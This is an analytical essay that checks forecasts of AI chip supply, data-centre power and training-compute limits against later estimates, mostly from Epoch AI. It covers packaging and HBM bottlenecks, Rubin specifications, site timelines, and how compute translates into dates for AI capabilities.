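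Whichever is scarcest of wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits chip output. Dean ruled out a shortage of logic wafers before 2028. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines. Even if that use doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity, it would reach at most 48% in 2027 (Dean gives about 40%).

For packaging and HBM, Dean started from suppliers' announcements. By his account, TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold each year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Packaging and HBM capacity had each reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean thought both figures were too cautious and raised the rate to 2-fold a year. He then divided it by 1.2 because the products were becoming harder to make. HBM makers, for example, were moving from 8-layer stacks to 12- and 16-layer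 ones. This gave a rate of about 1.65 for both inputs.

The two adjustments almost cancel out, so Dean's growth rate for chip output is very close to the suppliers' figure of 1.6.

### Taking the suppliers at their word

A forecaster who trusted the suppliers more than Dean did would keep the suppliers' figure of 1.6. The table shows three versions of the calculation for the 2.75 years from March 2025 to December 2027.

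| Assumption about packaging and HBM | Growth in chip output a year | Growth in computing power a year | Growth over 2.75 years | Stock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' 1.6, divided by 1.2 for difficulty | 1.33 | 1.80 | 5.0 times | 50 million |
| Suppliers' 1.6 with no cut | 1.60 | 2.16 | 8.3 times | 83 million |
| Dean's 2, divided by 1.2 | 1.65 | 2.23 | 9.0 times | 90 million |

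Dean's published total is 100 million instead of 90 million partly because of the extra efficiency he expected in 2027.

The cut for difficulty matters much more than the rest of Dean's judgement, since it changes the result by 33 million H100-equivalents. Whether it makes sense depends on what the suppliers meant. If TSMC was describing factory capacity, the cut makes sense because harder products would reduce the number of good packages produced. SK Hynix's figure was for demand. If it described the memory customers would receive, it already allowed for manufacturing problems, and cutting it would count them twice.

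The calculation also assumes that the stock grows as fast as yearly output, which is true only after output has grown steadily for some years. Starting from Dean's 2024 figures and adding up each year's output instead gives 63, 93 and 100 million. The calculation extends TSMC's plan a year past its end date, treats a demand forecast as a production plan, and uses two companies to represent every maker of packaging and HBM. Like Dean's model, it assumes that a given area of silicon will always need the same amount of memory.

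### The forecast against later estimates

By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Data centres need time to install chips, so only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Dean derived his figure of 18 million from shipments, so it is fairer to compare it with the number sold. It was 10% too low by that measure, but 12% to 50% too high as an estimate of the computing power in use.

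The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and that in 2025 companies added 2.7 times as much computing power as in 2024. Two of the later figures in this table follow from those ratios by arithmetic.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million |
| Output in 2025 | 11 million | about 13.3 million |
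| Growth in output, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold |

Dean started from a stock that was too large and then predicted too little growth, and the two errors partly offset each other.

The data used to judge him are also uncertain. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices to estimate that the company had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive put the totals outside China at 4 million and 3 million. Using these figures would raise the world total by just under a million H100-equivalents, or about 4%. An error of 10% is not much larger than the uncertainty in the data.

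A simple trend baseline would have done as well as the forecast. In Dean's own figures, the stock rose from 4 million to 8.5 million during 2024, and another year of the same growth gives 18 million, the number he predicted. When Hopper chips still supplied most of Nvidia's total computing power, Epoch AI estimated that this total had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. Applied to Dean's starting points, that rate gives 19.6 million at the end of 2025 and 99 million at the end of 2027. The supply model therefore added almost nothing to the headline number, but it did give a reason to think that suppliers could keep up with the trend.

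The 2025 result also cannot show which treatment of the suppliers' figures was best. Adding up yearly output gives a stock of 17.5 million at the end of 2025 with the difficulty cut and 19.3 million without it. Both are about as close to the later estimate as Dean's figure is. The versions move further apart each year, so data for 2027 will be a much better test.

### What the 2026 figures suggest

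Dean expected yearly output to grow 2.3-fold in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds through 2026, companies will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents that year and the stock will reach about 53 million, making Dean's forecast of a 40 million stock about a quarter too low. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's count of Broadcom's shipments.

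Growth may be slowing, however. Epoch AI sees some signs of this but does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a pause before Rubin arrives in volume. Any baseline also depends on which past period it extends. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Starting from 20 million, that rate would give 66 million at the end of 2026, while the 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026 would give about 52 million.

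### Forecasting from buyers' budgets

Forecasters can also start from what buyers say they will spend. Dean did this to estimate how the chips would be divided among their owners. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of it would go to AI servers, at about $23,000 per H100-equivalent, which gives 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Applying the same method to Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI brings the total for the five companies to 9.7 million.

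That is hard to reconcile with his supply model, in which the whole world produced only 11 million in 2025. The same five companies had obtained about 65% of the world's output in 2024, and at that share their budgets would imply total output of about 15 million in 2025. The later estimate of 13.3 million is closer to 15 million than to 11 million. One year is too little to show that budgets are a better guide, but the disagreement between the two methods was a useful warning that output might exceed 11 million.

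Forecasts based on budgets can also be wrong. The largest cloud companies have increased their investment by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI assumes that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives annual growth of about 2.2 times, almost the same as Dean's rate. But the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, when spending grew by about 70%, so Epoch widens its estimate of growth in 2026 to between two and three times.

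For forecasts of AI models, the computing power of the largest developer matters more than the world total. Dean predicted that the leading AI company would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, about 9% of a world total of 18 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, based mainly on the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power OpenAI disclosed. This was one of Dean's best predictions, but it does not test the dates for AI capabilities that AI 2027 derived from such figures.

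### Rubin's speed and memory

Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to enter mass production in late 2026 and to be six times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. He estimated its speed by multiplying the B200's by 1.2 for larger dies, 1.7 for TSMC's 3 nm process and 1.1 for other improvements. He was right about the date, since shipments began in August 2026. But Nvidia rates Rubin at about 8.3 times the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If the ratio is the same for 16-bit arithmetic, Dean's estimate was 28% too low.

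Nvidia had published that rating in March 2025, a few weeks before the forecast appeared, and Dean noted that he had not yet included the new details. Using the announcement would have improved this forecast. If Rubin's dies have 2.4 times the area of the H100's, as Dean assumed, the higher speed means efficiency will have grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over three years, not 1.35.

He was less accurate about memory, where he relied partly on online rumours. He listed 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 768 GB of memory for the later Rubin Ultra in 2027. The ordinary Rubin already has more bandwidth, at 22 TB/s, but only 288 GB of memory.

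These errors cannot have affected the results so far, because according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July 2026 quarter. The chip will matter mainly for the 2027 figures.

### Which component was scarce

Dean named packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) launched a dataset that makes it possible to check this. It covers the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and Epoch AI builds the estimates in three steps:

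1. Estimate how many chips of each type the companies made in each quarter. This starts from sales and adds unsold stock, including chips that export controls kept off the market.
2. Multiply by the components in each chip, and allow for those lost to manufacturing defects.
3. Shift the result back by the weeks between making the components and selling the chip, then divide by the world's supply in that quarter.

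For packaging, the second step is:

CoWoS wafers needed = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

If a wafer holds 16 packages and 95% of them work, making a million chips takes about 66,000 wafers. Epoch estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, such as $20,000 for 3 nm. It measures HBM supply in dollars and takes packaging capacity from analysts.

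Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. It has since revised these estimates to about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Dean's wafer calculation fits these figures well, since 3% in 2023 becomes 12% after two doublings.

A high share does not prove that a component was scarce, because few products other than AI accelerators use CoWoS or HBM. The four designers could have used 90% of the supply even if factories had been able to make more. Suppliers provide better evidence of scarcity. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year. The low share for logic is more informative, because it means AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers and other customers for more wafers. They could hardly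 do the same for packaging or HBM.

The bottleneck also shifted from packaging to memory during the year. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 but 84% a year later, after TSMC had expanded. Over the same period, their share of HBM rose from about 64% to 97%. Epoch's quarterly estimates are less reliable than its yearly ones, but the change is large. Dean was right about the two scarce components, but he gave both the same growth rate, so he could not have predicted this shift.

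### Why output grew faster than predicted

The component estimates help explain why Dean's growth rate for 2025 was too low. Nvidia, AMD and Google together used about 287,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 513,000 in 2025, or 1.8 times as many. Total computing power sold grew by a factor of 2.7, so computing power per wafer grew by a factor of about 1.5. Dean had predicted factors of about 1.65 for chip output and 1.35 for efficiency, so both predictions were somewhat low. The comparison is rough because the sales figure covers more companies than the wafer figure.

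The HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, or 1.9 times, but the four designers' spending on HBM grew 2.6 times, so their share of the market rose. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024 and could buy much less of it afterwards. A model that assumes AI companies' purchases grow in line with total supply would miss this kind of change even if the supply plan were accurate. The four designers already buy 97% of the supply, so their share cannot rise much further.

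AI chips also need more memory than they used to. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM for one large logic die. A B300, the later Blackwell chip, has 288 GB for two, which is 1.8 times as much per die. HBM output therefore has to grow faster than the total area of AI chips. Dean's model accounts for taller stacks being harder to make, but not for the increase in memory per die.

### TSMC's packaging plan

The analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses give TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of each year.

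| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth, from the middle of each range |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 times |

TSMC far exceeded its plan to double capacity in 2024. The plan Dean reported for the next two years looks accurate. Growth from 37,500 to 100,000 wafers a month averages 1.63 times a year, compared with the announced 1.6. But the 100,000 figure for 2026 is still a forecast, and the analysts who made it may have relied on TSMC's own statements.

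Dean's rate of 2 was nevertheless a better guide to how many packages TSMC would produce in 2025. Yearly production depends on average capacity over the year, not on capacity in December. Average capacity was about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024. If TSMC had expanded exactly 1.6-fold during 2025, from 37,500 to 60,000, the average for that year would have been about 49,000, or 1.9 times as much. Most of that increase would have come from machines TSMC had already installed by the end of 2024. A forecaster who applied a year-end growth rate to yearly output would have underestimated production in 2025 even though the plan was sound.

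By the same arithmetic, growth should slow in 2026, with average capacity rising about 1.6-fold. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology publication, still considered a packaging shortage unlikely that year, which fits the easing that Epoch found during 2025. DigiTimes expected suppliers to have capacity for 1.3 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging, and high-end accelerator shipments, measured in chips rather than computing power, to rise by nearly 30%.

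### Memory forecasts and the 2026 shortage

The memory market is difficult to predict even a year ahead. In November 2023 the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics forecast that sales of all types of memory chip would recover from a slump to about $130 billion in 2024, over 40% more than in 2023. Sales came to about $165 billion, over a quarter more than forecast. Memory prices rose sharply in 2024, so the error does not show that the forecasters misjudged how many chips factories would make.

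Growth in dollars can also be misleading for HBM. The market grew 1.9-fold in dollars, compared with SK Hynix's 1.6-fold growth in demand, but part of the difference may come from newer, more expensive types of HBM. Forecasting computing power requires the growth in gigabytes, which suppliers seldom publish.

In response to the shortage it described in December 2025, Micron raised its planned investment for the financial year from $18 billion to $20 billion and moved the first output from a new factory in Idaho forward to mid-2027. It also expected the HBM market to reach about $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously forecast. These plans could not add much memory in 2026, because a new factory takes years to build. In the short run, memory makers can increase HBM output mainly by making less ordinary memory, since both use DRAM dies.

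Micron's forecast implies that HBM revenue will grow about 1.4 times a year from 2025 to 2028, compared with 1.6 times in Dean's sources. If the quantity of memory grows at Micron's rate and efficiency grows 1.35 times a year, the computing power produced each year will grow about 1.9-fold in 2027, less than the 2.4-fold growth Dean predicted. Growth at that rate from 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would still give about 63 million in 2027, slightly more than the 60 million he forecast. Higher memory prices or more memory per chip would lower the 63 million figure.

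## Forecasts of when physical and industrial limits will bind

Dean's forecast stopped at the end of 2027. Forecasters who look further ahead often ask how much AI developers can expand before running short of something they cannot quickly get more of. In August 2024, Epoch AI tried to answer this for 2030. Its study dealt with training runs, the long computations that produce a finished model, and measured their size in total FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

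### Four limits on the size of a training run

Epoch estimated the largest training run that electricity, chip production, training data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. It then took the lowest of the four estimates, because a run must stay within all four limits.

| Limit | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power on a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
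| Power from linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays typical of 2024 hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The result was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4. Epoch expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

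The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and training compute had been growing fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth gives 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same number the study reached. The study therefore left the forecast unchanged but gave a reason to think the trend could last until 2030. That reason was not very strong, because the low end of the single-campus range is one-twentieth of the trend value.

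Announced plans mattered most for the power and chip estimates. For power, Epoch AI used Amazon's contract for 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW campus called Stargate, and utilities' growth plans. Dominion, the largest supplier in Northern Virginia, was planning for data-centre demand to grow 10–15% a year. At 15% a year, US data-centre capacity would rise from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, and one developer might get about a quarter of the remaining 30 GW, or 8 GW, for a single training run.

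Epoch compared this with the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s and 27 MW, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

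For chips, Epoch started from the TSMC and SK Hynix growth figures that Dean later used, both about 60% a year. It also considered AMD's forecast of 70% annual growth in the data-centre chip market. From these it projected that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Epoch based its data estimate on the amount of text, images and video on the internet, and its latency estimate on measurements of existing hardware.

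### The latency limit on training

Developers train a model on one batch of data at a time. The chips work through the model's layers in order, then go back through them to calculate corrections, and update the weights before starting the next batch. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic within each step, but the steps still have to follow one another. Each takes a minimum time because the chips have to start a calculation and exchange the results:

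minimum training time = number of batches × number of layers × minimum time per layer

Epoch AI counted eight matrix multiplications for each layer, four in each direction. Starting one takes about 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from eight chips in a server takes another 9.2. Eight of these steps take about 110 microseconds, which Epoch rounded up to 120. The limit for a nine-month run then works out as follows:

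1. A model with 700 trillion weights needs about 14 quadrillion tokens of training data, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight.
2. With 60 million tokens in each batch, this makes about 233 million batches.
3. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, so each batch can take at most 0.1 seconds.
4. At 120 microseconds per layer, the model can have about 850 layers, roughly the depth that Epoch's assumptions imply for a model of this size.

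Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which gives a limit of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. A run this large would need to exchange results between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

Under these assumptions, halving the delay or doubling the batch size raises the limit by a factor of about 2.8. Developers cannot keep enlarging batches, because beyond a certain size extra tokens hardly improve each update, but they can connect more chips directly. Epoch assumed eight-chip servers, and Nvidia has since connected 72 chips with fast links in one rack, so the limit is probably higher now. Even the low end of Epoch's range for the limit was 15 times larger than the training run it expected for 2030.

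Linking distant campuses adds fairly little delay because they exchange results only once per batch. Epoch calculated that signals would take 110 milliseconds to travel twice around an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. A 300-day run could still include 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. If a single 2024 network switch connected each site, the largest run would be only 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but companies can install more switches and fibre.

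### The estimates against 2026 data

The computing power of the chips produced each year grew by a factor of about 2.7 in 2025, near the top of the range Epoch AI had projected. Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each chip to grow 44%, which together give a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. It also estimated that the 2030 training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 100 million worldwide if one developer could get a fifth of them. Companies had sold 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would pass 100 million before the end of 2027.

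Power use has also grown faster than the study's central projection. The study put North American AI data centres at 3 GW at the end of 2023 and projected growth of about 47% a year, which gives roughly 8 GW by mid-2026. By then AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's research list *AI data centers*. The comparison is loose because the second figure is global, but the projection was too low unless most of that computing was outside North America.

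A single 6 GW campus is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest planned, with 2,263 MW expected for computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028, or roughly 3 GW with cooling. The record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would be above 4 GW by then. Either companies have yet to start building some larger sites, or growth at single sites will slow. Either way, a developer wanting 6 GW in 2028 would probably have to link several campuses.

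Official assessments have become more optimistic too. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that chip supply might not keep up with demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes chip constraints as significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. It also projects enough electricity for training runs of about 10 GW. Its support for Epoch's conclusion is not fully independent, because it uses the same range as Epoch, 10% to 40%, for one company's share of the world's AI chips.

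### Planned and actual power at five data centres

Forecasts for individual data centres can be checked sooner than forecasts for 2030. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used satellite images, permits and company statements to forecast when five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch's ranking a year later gives only IT power, the capacity for computing equipment. Epoch converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and usually by 1.4 for others.

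| Site | Month forecast for 1 GW | IT power in late 2026 | Approximate facility power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | Passed, probably around March |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | Passed, probably after early April |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, borderline | at most 676 MW | at most 950 MW | Probably not yet |
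| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 810–950 MW | Probably not yet |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | Passed by early November |

The figures for Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta come from an undated Epoch AI list. The dates in the last column are inferred from computing capacity estimates that Epoch AI published in June 2026, assuming that a site's power grows in proportion to its computing capacity. New Carlisle, for example, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents in December and 690,000 in late March.

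Four of the five sites were therefore probably late, by between one month and more than seven, although Epoch AI made the forecasts only two to eight months ahead. Part of the delay may come from Epoch's practice of giving the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached the threshold, which makes delays more likely than early arrivals. The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Prometheus may already have passed 1 GW. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

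In 2025 Epoch forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026. The accuracy of that forecast depends on the site's electrical power, which is uncertain. At 946 megawatts the site probably has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch's undated list puts it at 1,246 megawatts, which would make the forecast almost exactly right. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have been about as accurate. The largest site grew from 100,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and October 2025, and the same growth rate through the end of 2026 gives about 1.5 million.

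Plans for later phases have changed more. Epoch AI expected the first part of Fairwater Wisconsin to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be running by September 2027. The first part was running by mid-April, but Epoch now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months later than it first expected. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a Stargate campus in 2024, but by June 2026 Epoch was tracking eight OpenAI sites under that name, owned by Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42. None of them was planned to reach 5 GW.

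None of this measures how often companies cancel projects. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, so its list leaves out the weakest announcements. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that planners in Wilmington, Ohio, postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because of unanswered questions. It also describes "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. Adding up every request for power would overestimate future capacity, but there is too little evidence to say by how much.

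### Skilled labour in chip factories

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt estimated how much a shortage of experienced engineers and technicians would limit AI chip manufacturing over a decade. They concluded that manufacturing capacity alone was unlikely to provide more than 10^36 FLOP in total by 2034.

The world's stock of AI chips could keep growing at roughly its recent rate for nine years and still use only about 0.5% of that limit. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed performs about 6 × 10^22 operations a year. If the stock grew 2.5-fold each year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it could perform about 5 × 10^33 operations a year by the end of 2034. The estimated limit rules out some extremely fast scenarios but gives little reason to expect a slowdown before 2030. Negele and colleagues themselves consider a significant expansion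 of manufacturing plausible.

The strongest argument against a labour limit is that AI companies can take over capacity at factories that already have trained staff. AI chips used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for AI chips until 2030, the largest possible training run would be about ten times larger than at AI's expected share of those lines. That would take capacity away from phones and PCs without requiring many new logic engineers. The argument is weaker for packaging and HBM, because AI chips already use most of the output and suppliers would have to train more people to expand it.

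### Longer lead times

Epoch AI has also argued, in an essay in its newsletter, that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since they don't know what it would earn. They prefer to expand by about tenfold, see whether the resulting AI products sell, and then decide whether to continue. Each expansion takes longer than the last:

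| What a developer has to do | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

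The essay estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

So far, investors have not waited for results. By Epoch AI's estimates, only one of OpenAI's eight Stargate sites, Abilene, had any computing capacity in June 2026, but construction was already under way at the other seven. If companies start new projects before earlier ones finish, longer lead times delay each project, but the delays do not add up. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so an extra year per step would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years instead of five.

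Lead times may also be shorter than the essay's estimates. It gave late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but Epoch now projects completion in 2028. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. For chip factories, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study by VerWey of 635 projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The essay's figure of 4–5 years is consistent with this because it also includes permits and other preparation, but companies can do some of that preparation before they have the money to build.

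*GATE* treats long lead times as a cost. It assumes that the extra cost of expanding quickly rises with the third to fifth power of the speed, compared with the square for ordinary investment. Doubling the speed would then multiply the extra cost by 8 to 32 instead of 4. These exponents are not measured, but the approach makes sense for forecasting because a company in a hurry can often pay more to get equipment or electricity sooner.

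### A 2021 essay and its author's review

Few forecasters go back and grade their own predictions about limits. The author of *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay from late 2021, did so four years later. The essay opposed the view that chips would soon stop improving and that AI would then run out of affordable computing power. The review, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, reaches these verdicts:

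| Claim in 2021 | Verdict four years later |
|---|---|
| Interconnect would keep getting faster | Right: the ambitious targets were met or exceeded |
| Transistor density would keep rising on trend | Below trend, mainly because on-chip memory had almost stopped shrinking |
| DRAM density had stopped improving | Too pessimistic: it still doubles about once a decade |
| New kinds of memory offered large gains | Overrated: most have gone quiet since 3D XPoint failed |
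| Developers could spend far more on computing | Right |

The essay correctly predicted that developers would have much more computing power, but it was partly wrong about the source. Spending and faster links between chips contributed more than denser memory. Some claims can't be graded because AI chips improved so quickly, mostly through specialised matrix units, that the effect of smaller transistors is hard to isolate. The author considers 3D logic stacking still too speculative to judge.

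The author wrongly expected a new memory technology to succeed, reasoning that ten candidates for one problem gave good odds that at least one would work. The author now thinks the plainest available solution usually wins. If each candidate independently had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%. But new memory technologies tend to fail for the same reason, because ordinary memory keeps getting cheaper and buyers stay with it. If all ten succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be only 5%.

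Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the 2021 essay, gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. He later attributed the tenfold gain to better transistors (about a factor of two) and low-precision matrix units (a factor of five). The essay's author was more pessimistic because transistor density, if it stayed on trend, would improve slightly less than tenfold by 2028, and energy efficiency usually improves more slowly than density.

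The review estimates the gain by late 2025 at about 2.9 times, for both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and extrapolates to roughly 8 times by 2028. Both figures came from an AI model, Claude, and the author treats them with some irony. If the 2.9-fold gain took four years, the same growth rate gives only about 6.4 times by the end of 2028. Counting the move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would roughly double that, to about 13. Including 4-bit arithmetic seems fair because Cannell expected most of the gain to come from low precision, but his original forecast did not specify a format, so it could be judged either right or wrong in 2028.

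### Have predicted limits held?

Predicted limits on a single component have often been real, including those on clock frequency, on-chip memory and packaging. But total computing power kept growing in each case because engineers or buyers found other ways to increase it, such as adding processor cores or packaging lines.

Other expected limits, such as the end of transistor shrinking, have been pushed back. Large data centres have tended to open months late but still set records. These cases are a biased sample, because people enjoy retelling false alarms, and they come from a period when spending on chips was rising. Still, they suggest that a warning about one component is better evidence of higher costs, some delay or a change of technique than of a halt in total growth.

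A limit on money would be harder to get around, because most ways around the other limits are expensive. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text for training will run out at around the same time. If spending stopped growing, developers would gain compute only as chips became cheaper for the same performance. In June 2026, Epoch found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Two months later, it argued from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both findings can be true, because companies can borrow or sell shares as long as investors expect AI to be profitable.

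## From compute forecasts to dates for AI capabilities

Knowing how much computing power companies will have is not enough to date an AI capability. A forecaster who starts from an announced chip has to estimate six things in turn:

1. the target, meaning the chip's announced performance and date;
2. the chip that the company actually delivers;
3. the installed stock, meaning the chips that data centres have running;
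4. the share of that stock that one developer uses;
5. the part of that share that goes into useful training or inference;
6. the capability that the developer gets out of it.

Chip makers, suppliers and data-centre builders publish a lot about the first three. The last three depend on developers' private decisions, and outsiders can check much less about them.

### From the world's chips to one training run

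Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents made up about 10% to 15% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million that December. DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know exactly how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

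One developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's, but not indefinitely. In 2025, OpenAI's roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that, at those rates, two developers starting with a combined 20% of the world's computing power would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the total.

Developers also divide their computing power among several uses. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 total for research and training and the rest to serve users. In 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its computing power for experiments and the rest for final training runs and serving users.

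Because of this division, a forecaster who correctly predicts how many chips a developer has can still badly misjudge the size of its final training run. Suppose a developer has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each rated at 10^15 16-bit operations a second and achieving 40% of that. Together, they can perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. If half the chips serve users and only a tenth of the others carry out the final training run, the run uses less than 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about a twentieth of the total.

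### A two-year hardware delay, worked through

The last step, from compute to capability, depends on algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as reducing the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Forecasters combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

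*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, all around three to four times a year. If efficiency triples each year and training compute quadruples, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A capability that needs about 20,000 times today's effective compute would then be four years away.

Now suppose training compute stops growing for two years and then resumes at its old rate. If algorithms keep improving during the pause, they provide a ninefold gain, and the capability arrives after 5.1 years instead of four. If algorithms improve only as fast as compute grows, they stall too, and the capability arrives after six years.

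A late chip seldom stops compute from growing, because developers can buy more of the older chips if suppliers have enough. If chips normally become 30% more cost-effective each year, two years without improvement leave a developer with about 40% less compute than planned, which delays the capability date by only a few months.

| What happens for two years | Delay if algorithms improve independently | Delay if algorithms depend on compute |
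|---|---|---|
| Training compute stops growing | 13 months | 24 months |
| Chips stop improving, but spending keeps growing | 2.5 months | 4.5 months |

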